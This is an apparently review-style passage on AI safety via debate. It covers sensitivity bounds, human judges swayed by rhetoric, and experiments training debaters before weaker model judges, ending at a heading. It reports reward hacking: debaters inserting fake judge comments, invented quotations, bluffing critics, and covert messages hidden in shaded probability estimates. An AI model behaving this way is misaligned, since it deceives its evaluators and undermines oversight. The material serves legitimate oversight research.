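The measure that Bob calculates is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse the conclusion. Sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The program spreads as much weight as possible over the sensitive blocks, while the blocks that contain any one sub-claim may have a total weight of at most 1:

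ρ = max Σ_B w_B, with w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

A linear program has a dual, a matching problem whose optimum has the same value. The dual here puts weights t_i on the individual sub-claims:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, with t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The dual assigns weights to the sub-claims so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. The maximum measures how well a liar can hide errors. Bob uses the weights in the minimum to decide where to look, picking sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the ρ in their stability condition equals this minimum sum.

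When Alice says that two thirds of the sources support a majority claim, at least one sixth of all the sources must be errors among those two thirds for the conclusion to be false. This gives

ρ = (2/3)/(1/6) = 4.

If exactly 66 of the 99 sources support Alice's conclusion, overturning it takes 17 errors. Bob puts a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. He ignores the other 33 because errors about them could only strengthen Alice's conclusion.

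If 50 of 99 sources support the claim, one error among the 50 is enough to overturn it. Each of those 50 sources is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. If the conclusion requires all q sub-claims to hold, each sub-claim needs a weight of 1 for the same reason, so ρ = q.

### Why a false claim gets caught

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and her split passes both checks. Some of her answers must be wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. Reversing those answers would make all her answers correct and reverse her conclusion, so B is a sensitive block. The dual gives B a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob's random choice falls in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

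If it does, Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. Bob stays on false answers through all d levels with probability at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d),

and then the human sees the error. If Alice fails a check along the way, she loses sooner. Bob needs to understand only the structure of her argument and never has to know which sub-claims are false.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob catches the lie in at least 1 of 64 runs on average. An honest Alice who can answer all her own sub-claims never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. The chance that a false claim survives N runs is at most (63/64)^N, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. Each run requires one human judgment, whereas checking the whole argument would require 99³ = 970,299 judgments if every step has 99 sub-claims.

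The cost rises quickly as arguments become more sensitive. The table assumes three levels and 99 sub-claims per step.

| Argument at every step | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority decides, and Alice says all 99 sub-claims hold | 1.98 | 1 in 7.8 | 34 |
| A majority decides, and Alice says two thirds hold | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| A majority decides, and Alice says 50 hold | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
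| All 99 sub-claims must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

In the last case, repeated sampling takes more judgments than checking every leaf (a claim at the bottom of the argument). Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for such an argument, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 leaves.

Low sensitivity at each step does not help if the argument is deep. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, Alice splits every claim into two sub-claims that must both hold, so ρ is only 2. After 13 levels, Bob's chance of reaching the error is 1 in 2^13, or 1 in 8,192, no better than picking a final step at random.

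The protocol also treats the human's answers as the truth. If the human makes a random mistake in 1% of judgments, an honest Alice would get through 293 runs without losing only about 5% of the time. The judge could instead look at how often Alice loses, which is about 1% of runs for a true claim and at least 2.5% for a false one, but this takes more runs. Repetition cannot correct a bias that affects every judgment in the same way. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about such biases, Irving replied that they could make the full argument unsafe before debate begins to shorten it.

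### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no cleverer set of rules can do much better with the same information. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker, who sees Alice's whole argument, can talk to her freely and can choose each question in light of earlier answers. The checker has only black-box access to human judgment. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who errs with probability at most ε needs at least

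(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgments. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the minimum is 63. The protocol uses 293 to reach the same confidence, so it is within a factor of five of the best possible.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, Alice's conclusion is true, and the checker asks at most m questions. The sensitivities of the individual steps multiply, so the whole argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. A liar can therefore choose among many sets of leaves, each of which would overturn the conclusion if the human answers to its leaves changed. If the set is drawn at random from a suitable distribution, the checker asks about at most m/ρ^d of its leaves on average. For at least one set H, the expected number is no higher than this average, so the probability that the checker asks about at least one leaf in H is at most m/ρ^d.

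In the other world, the human answers on H are reversed and Alice's conclusion is false. The checker can distinguish the two worlds only by querying H, because all other answers and Alice's strategy are the same in both. The probabilities of accepting her conclusion in the two worlds therefore differ by at most m/ρ^d. A reliable checker accepts with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and at most ε in the second, a difference of at least 1 − 2ε, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

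This rules out a protocol that can check every argument with few human judgments. If a conclusion depends on 10,000 separate steps that must all be correct, a checker with a 1% error rate has to consult at least 9,800 human judgments. The bound applies to the particular argument Alice gives, not only to a contrived worst case. It counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so doubly-efficient debate does not violate it. In that protocol the human makes one judgment, but Bob has already consulted the others while working through the argument.

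### Which assumptions might be relaxed

The lower bound applies to a particular argument, so Alice may avoid a high bound by finding a different argument for the same claim. Independent lines of evidence can reduce an argument's sensitivity, but long mathematical proofs usually lack them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

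Li and colleagues most want to relax the assumption of black-box access. A classical theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE question. This works because the verifier can inspect the computation and rewrite it in algebraic form. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgment.

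In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study what a single prover can do without that code. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation that consults a black box. The difficulty comes from computations whose result depends on every answer from the black box, as in the debate lower bound, so the barrier is not specific to debate.

Their own protocols cover two exceptions. In one, the result stays the same even if up to a fraction δ of the black box's answers are wrong, so a verifier can check the result with on the order of 1/δ questions, assuming a cheating prover is limited to polynomial time. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. It also requires everyone to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas Alice can build her argument as the debate proceeds.

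The other exception restricts the black box instead of the argument, requiring it to behave like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a lie about one answer leads to wrong answers nearly everywhere, and one question to the black box is enough. Chen and colleagues show that a database can be put in this form and hope to extend the method to black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgment has this structure. Irving noted in the comments that a similar algebraic rewriting could make any argument stable, but he called it silly because Alice would no longer know the answers to her own sub-claims.

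The bound also assumes that each leaf is a different question. If all 10,000 steps depended on the same human judgment, one query would settle them. Related judgments might allow a smaller reduction in queries if the checker knew how they were related. Li and colleagues also suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on what Alice can compute, since he can solve the same problems as she can, but they leave open whether any protocol can use this to reduce the number of queries.

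## Human judges swayed by rhetoric and prior belief

The debate theorems assume that human judgments are correct apart from random variation. People also make systematic errors, where many of them get the same question wrong for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the conditions for debate to work. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* names possible sources of error in human supervision, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

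### What systematic errors do to the guarantee

Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that debate is a shortcut for a longer procedure that consults people at many points, so it can only be as safe as that procedure. If people's mistakes lead the longer procedure to a wrong answer, even a perfect debate protocol will reproduce that answer.

The number of human mistakes a dishonest debater needs depends on the structure of the argument. Li and colleagues' protocol has three levels and 99 sub-claims per step. If every sub-claim must hold, a dishonest debater, Alice, needs people to wrongly accept only one false leaf, however often the judge repeats the debate. If only a majority must hold and Alice says that 66 of the 99 do, she has to be wrong about at least 17 of them at every level, so people would have to wrongly accept at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves. This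 is a strong safeguard if their mistakes are unrelated, but a weak one if a single prejudice, such as too much trust in a famous journal, causes them all.

A dishonest Bob can exploit errors too. The debate follows only one branch, and he doesn't have to choose it at random, so he can lead the judge to a single true leaf that people wrongly reject. Alice may be able to answer that leaf as people would and rely on the others, but only if she knows about the mistake in advance.

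Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking" in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that robustness has to hold for the claims an adversary could steer the debate towards, not just on average.

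### Early experiments with human judges

The first experiments with written debates were not designed to exploit judges' biases. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a story that the judge could not see. They found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They attributed most wrong verdicts to poor performance by the debater with the right answer, who often chose weak quotations. According to Carro and colleagues' review, optimising the debaters for persuasiveness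 made the judges more accurate.

### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether a debater can gain an advantage through rhetoric alone. Language models argued about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a high school's star quarterback disappears before an important game. His mother says she realised he was missing when she found his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but his friends have already seen the lunch in his locker. One debater correctly accuses the mother, who locked him in a room to keep him from playing. The other accuses the quarterback himself.

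Each debate has six turns, in which the two sides present facts, make their accusations and reply to each other. The judge reads only the debate. Liu and colleagues generated one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones for every story, for a total of 68 across all stories. In each manipulated debate, they rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles and left the opponent's turns unchanged. They applied each style to both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

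After exclusions, 369 participants had each judged one debate, with a small bonus for picking the right suspect. The main analysis fits the model

logit P(side A wins) = α + βX,

where X is +1 if side A uses the manipulation, −1 if side B does and 0 if neither does. The reported shift is half the difference between side A's chance of winning when it uses the manipulation and when its opponent does. This came to 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would win half of all ordinary debates would therefore win about 59% when it used manipulation and about 41% when its opponent did.

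The results for individual styles are much less certain, because only about 80 people were due to judge each one.

| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Argues at greater length and adds a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Arranges the argument to exploit people's tendency to stay close to what they hear first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
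| Jargon | Uses technical or legal-sounding language that adds no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Uses flawed reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four estimates favour the manipulated side, but none is statistically significant, and there is no evidence that the styles differ in strength.

Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each one, and the team kept it only if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away, regenerating the rest. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and an unscreened set would probably have had a smaller effect. However, a system trained to win debates would also keep the tactics that work, and it could select them by their effect on the actual judge.

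Speaking order also seems to have mattered. Participants chose the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The order never changed within a story, so some of this gap may exist because two of the stories were easier. But the first speaker won about 60% of the time in both pairs of stories, which suggests that speaking first helped. A protocol can remove this advantage by having both sides write at the same time.

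About 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using manipulation, and 48% of them chose that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. Warnings might therefore help, although participants were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict, so some may have found fault with the side they had already rejected. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Directing judges towards that kind of evidence may therefore help, but nobody has tested this yet.

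### Prior beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues measured whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the 507 participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

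Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. When the final question was about a related subtopic rather than the one debated, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

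The improvement is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The debate group started ten points below the single-adviser group, so part of its gain may be a return towards the average. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and 53 is within the range expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger in a larger pool that also includes people who later discussed the debate in groups, where 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75%, but discarded almost three quarters of them. A developer could use such a filter in training, but would have to pay for many judgments that go unused.

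Debate did not consistently make model judges more accurate. With no assigned belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite a statistically significant change), and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to adopt a correct or a mistaken belief, and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to keep whichever it was given. With a mistaken belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after. These results may partly reflect instruction-following, since the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were good enough.

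Some model judges decide wrongly even when the honest debater rebuts its opponent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined 12 logic debates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Judges can also err mainly by endorsing wrong answers, which threatens soundness more than completeness. In 14 of the 20 combinations of judge, task and format reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's errors were of this kind.

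### How both results can be right

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate in which both sides followed the same rules. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another and did not measure what participants would have believed without one, so their result does not show that debate makes people less accurate. A debate can improve a person's judgment and still favour the side that is better at rhetoric.

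The effects are of similar size, though. If honest debaters won 57.6% of evenly matched debates and lost 8.6 points when only the liar used manipulation, they would win 49%. The tasks differ too much for this calculation to be a forecast, but it shows that rhetoric could cancel a modest advantage for the truth.

For training, the main question is whether rhetoric helps liars more than it helps honest debaters. If it helps both equally, both will learn to use it, and the effects may largely cancel out. Khan and colleagues found gains from more persuasive debaters, which is some evidence for this hopeful view. Liu and colleagues let only one side use manipulation at a time, so their experiment cannot answer the question. They also told the models which tactics to use, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* documents that models can learn to exploit model judges without instructions.

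### When more judges help

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries as a defence against judge hacking. The classical argument for juries is a formula that *Accord* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes on a blockchain, applies to paid jurors. If each of N judges is right with probability p, their errors are independent and N is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N.

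When judges vote independently, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be right if each judge is better than a coin toss, and less likely if each is worse. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a panel of seven is right 71% of the time, and that of a panel of 101 about 98%. If each judge's chance is 40%, those figures fall to 29% and 2%.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on four fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. A single judge is right 78% of the time overall. A panel of 101 is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80% of the time. The panel's average is slightly higher, but an adversary who can choose the question beats it nearly every time, compared with 70% of the time against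 a single judge.

Judges who share mistakes also add less information than their number suggests. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's average vote as

(1/K) ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r],

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. When r is 0.5, seven judges are worth only 1.75 independent ones, and no panel is worth more than two. In the study's own tests, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

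Of the human juries that Carro and colleagues tested, the most accurate used weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with a rise from 43.1% to 62.5% under ordinary majority voting. These figures come from regrouping verdicts that participants had already given. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean that weighting led to only two more correct final verdicts than majority voting. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

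With model judges, neither form of voting produced a significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. This is unsurprising because Carro and colleagues gave most judges in half of the panels a mistaken belief, and a majority vote tends to preserve such a belief however many judges share it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-workers had predicted this.

Requiring identical models to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that did not have to agree, judges who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. But in mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.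 The panels varied both the models and their assigned personalities, so the experiment does not show which kind of diversity helped. Diversity should help when it gives judges different weaknesses, but it offers little protection against a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

### Steering the judge with true statements

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may form beliefs about other questions during the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that an honest debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Suppose Alice correctly argues that caffeine helps students learn, but also wants the judge to distrust studies funded by drinks companies. Whenever she mentions a weakness in the research, she can use a company-funded study as the example. All her statements are true and she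 wins the debate, but the judge also comes away distrusting company-funded studies, a view that nobody examined.

Holland and colleagues give the debater two objectives. The task objective Φ is to win, and the latent objective Ψ is some other effect on the judge. The debater maximises the expected value of

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective, while keeping its chance of winning at or above a threshold γ. If many strategies win often enough, the debater can choose among them according to Ψ.

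They apply this to doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states the probability of a "yes" for each human judgment. Their Ψ measures, in bits, how much the debate reveals about a hidden fact irrelevant to the task. Alice can reveal the fact by shading her estimates slightly up if it is true and slightly down if it is false. The protocol tolerates small errors. In the simplest case, where K = 1, the judge rejects a disputed estimate only if it differs from the measured frequency by at least 1/600. The K-Lipschitz condition protects the verdict from small errors, so slight shading hardly changes Alice's chance of winning.

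The information revealed grows with the square of the shading, and it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the debate has revealed everything about the hidden fact. If Alice shades too much, Bob can successfully challenge her, which lowers her chance of winning. But she can shade less and still reveal a good deal, with almost no effect on that chance. Suppose each judgment would normally be an even split, and Alice shades every estimate by 0.001. Someone who knows her scheme and counts the "yes" answers could guess the hidden fact correctly about 58% of the time after 10,000 rounds and about 98% after a million.

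As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob check a sliding window of recent rounds for persistent discrepancies, as well as checking each estimate separately. Averaging over 100 independent rounds reduces random error to a tenth of that in a single round but does not reduce steady shading, which makes much smaller shading detectable. The check requires more work from the judge but leaves each debater's sampling work per round unchanged. It limits this way of revealing information, and Holland and colleagues do not claim that it stops others.

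Their measure covers the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge notices it. Probabilities that are off by a thousandth are unlikely to influence a person, but another AI system that knew the scheme could read the message. The theorem therefore applies more to covert communication than to persuasion, and the remedy cannot check the caffeine example, where Alice influences a person through her choice of evidence.

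## Training models by debate before a weaker judge

Training by debate takes tens of thousands of verdicts, more than people can give, so experimenters usually use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a single debate, because training reinforces any behavior that exploits them.

### The verdict as a reward

When the reward in reinforcement learning is a judge's verdict, the model learns whatever wins the judge over. That may be careful mathematics, or a confident tone if the judge falls for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training reward without doing the intended task better.

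Models can learn to exploit judges even without debate. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores each answer on its own, and a model trained against the same judge for long enough tends to find the judge's systematic errors. Debate adds an opponent that can point out false claims, but the opponent trains against the same judge, so it can learn to exploit those errors too.

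*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that this kind of training made a judge more accurate. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a reading-comprehension question with two possible answers. Later experiments let the model propose its own answer, so researchers could also measure whether the answers improved.

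### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and other researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

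One model played both debaters. Each debate had three steps:

1. Alice wrote a solution that ended in a final answer.
2. Bob read the solution and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct.

Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

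The team compared this with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the other, Alice's reward came from the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on how well training with a judge can work. In the first two rows of the table, the team used the true answers only to measure progress.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
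|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because both differences are small. The critic would have closed only 23% of the gap if the peak with a critic were at the bottom of its 95% interval (73.69%), and 66% if the peak with true answers were at the bottom of its interval (75.85%). The team ran the training with true answers only once, but ran it three times without a critic and four times with a critic. They also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow.

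As training continued past the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its peak with one. This difference matters more in practice than the peak itself, because a developer needs the true answers to know when to stop training, and debate is meant for tasks where nobody has them.

### How the judge held up

The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If the judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, then

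MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.80 and the MCC is 0.58. If she then learns to write more persuasively, the judge might accept 74 of her right answers and 23 of her wrong ones. Her average reward rises to 0.97 and the MCC falls to 0.17, although she still solves only 75 problems.

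In the runs without a critic, the reward rose while the MCC steadily fell. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

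Critics helped more when the judge was weaker. The team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice soon learned to exploit this judge, and accuracy fell. A critique slowed the decline, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, the extra round did not help the normal judge.

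However, the debaters did not become more honest. Before the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and Alice turned to capital letters and accusations in reply. The extra round still improved the verdicts and the solutions.

The team also tested whether a hostile debater could spoil the training. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but because correct solutions earned more reward, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team acknowledge that this is a mild test. A goal that a model has learned may be much harder to train away than an instruction in its prompt.

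### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. The team therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits gave similar results. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held up.

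Bob's standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he received more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, so by the end he rarely conceded. The team think debate training will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

The word limit also restricts honest critics, since 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The limit protects against one known weakness of this judge, but a more capable critic might find another that takes only 20 words to exploit.

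A separate test suggests that the judge limited Bob's progress. The team stopped training Alice and used the true answers to reward Bob. Bob learned to say reliably whether Alice's solutions were correct, but improved only slowly when the task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

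Exploits may also spread easily from one problem to another. The reward Alice earned on her training problems carried over to new problems better when it came from the judge than when it came from the true answers. The team attributes this to the judge having similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in the training data could teach a model to hack the judge on many others.

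### When critics learned to bluff

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with more mixed results. With Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, models trained with a critic gave more accurate answers than those trained without one, though less accurate than those trained on true answers. But in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

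The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. A stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' starting model, made the same mistake more slowly.

Accuracy could keep rising because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per problem and subtracted the average reward from each debate's reward. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more than average, even though the judge rejects most of them. Solutions stop improving only when the critic's attacks work equally well on correct and wrong ones.

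They blame the fact that the critic speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects the solution. But both are also true of DeepMind's basic protocol, so these two features alone cannot explain the difference. The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debaters' starting model |
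| Problems | Competition-style, with much left to learn | Easier, and largely within the starting model's ability |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words |
| Runs | Four with a critic, three without | One for each format and judge |

The DeepMind team emphasise that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and think they had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave it something to learn. A model with little left to learn about the mathematics may also gain more from learning to persuade. The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation, because DeepMind's own critics took over when they had no limit. Judge strength probably also contributed, since DeepMind's critics bluffed too when the judge was weakened. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

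Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. They had hoped for a positive result and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic. They suggest penalising critics for false objections or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or only expose subtler failures.

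### What an untrained critic adds

Some of the benefit of debate may come simply from having a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so it did not have to attack correct ones. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

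Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They found that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the debaters aren't being trained.

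A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the forum post about the work, objected that the scoring might favour debate. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge handles right answers and how well it handles wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making judges less inclined to agree with the proposer. But in the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones, whereas a general shift towards rejection would have affected both.

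It is less clear whether training the critic helps. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and selecting those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, selection made the answers more persuasive and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but optimising the critic as well gave no statistically significant gain. By contrast, the DeepMind team found in preliminary tests that untrained critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Wells and colleagues mention unpublished results that suggest otherwise.

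### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

These experiments used a single critique or a short exchange. Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim and Alice earns points by predicting his errors. According to their abstract, the debaters settled into "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their data support only the weaker conclusion that the debaters barely learned.

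The main experiment used two copies of Meta's Llama 3.2, Alice and Bob, on reading-comprehension questions. Each had 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with Bob trained in every round and Alice in every fifth, so she had at most 20 updates. Her behaviour barely changed from the starting model's, and her average reward stayed mostly negative. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either, and the larger one took four days to run 120 rounds.

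In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and nearly all of Bob's probabilities were close to 50%. The theorem assumes both debaters play far better than this. Guan and Hou also rewarded Bob for matching a stronger model's labels, whereas in the original protocol his score is the negative of Alice's. Such labels would not be available for questions no trusted model can answer.

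Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. However, their results show that a developer can prove a protocol gives debaters good incentives without knowing how to train debaters to respond to those incentives.

### How wrong verdicts multiply mistakes

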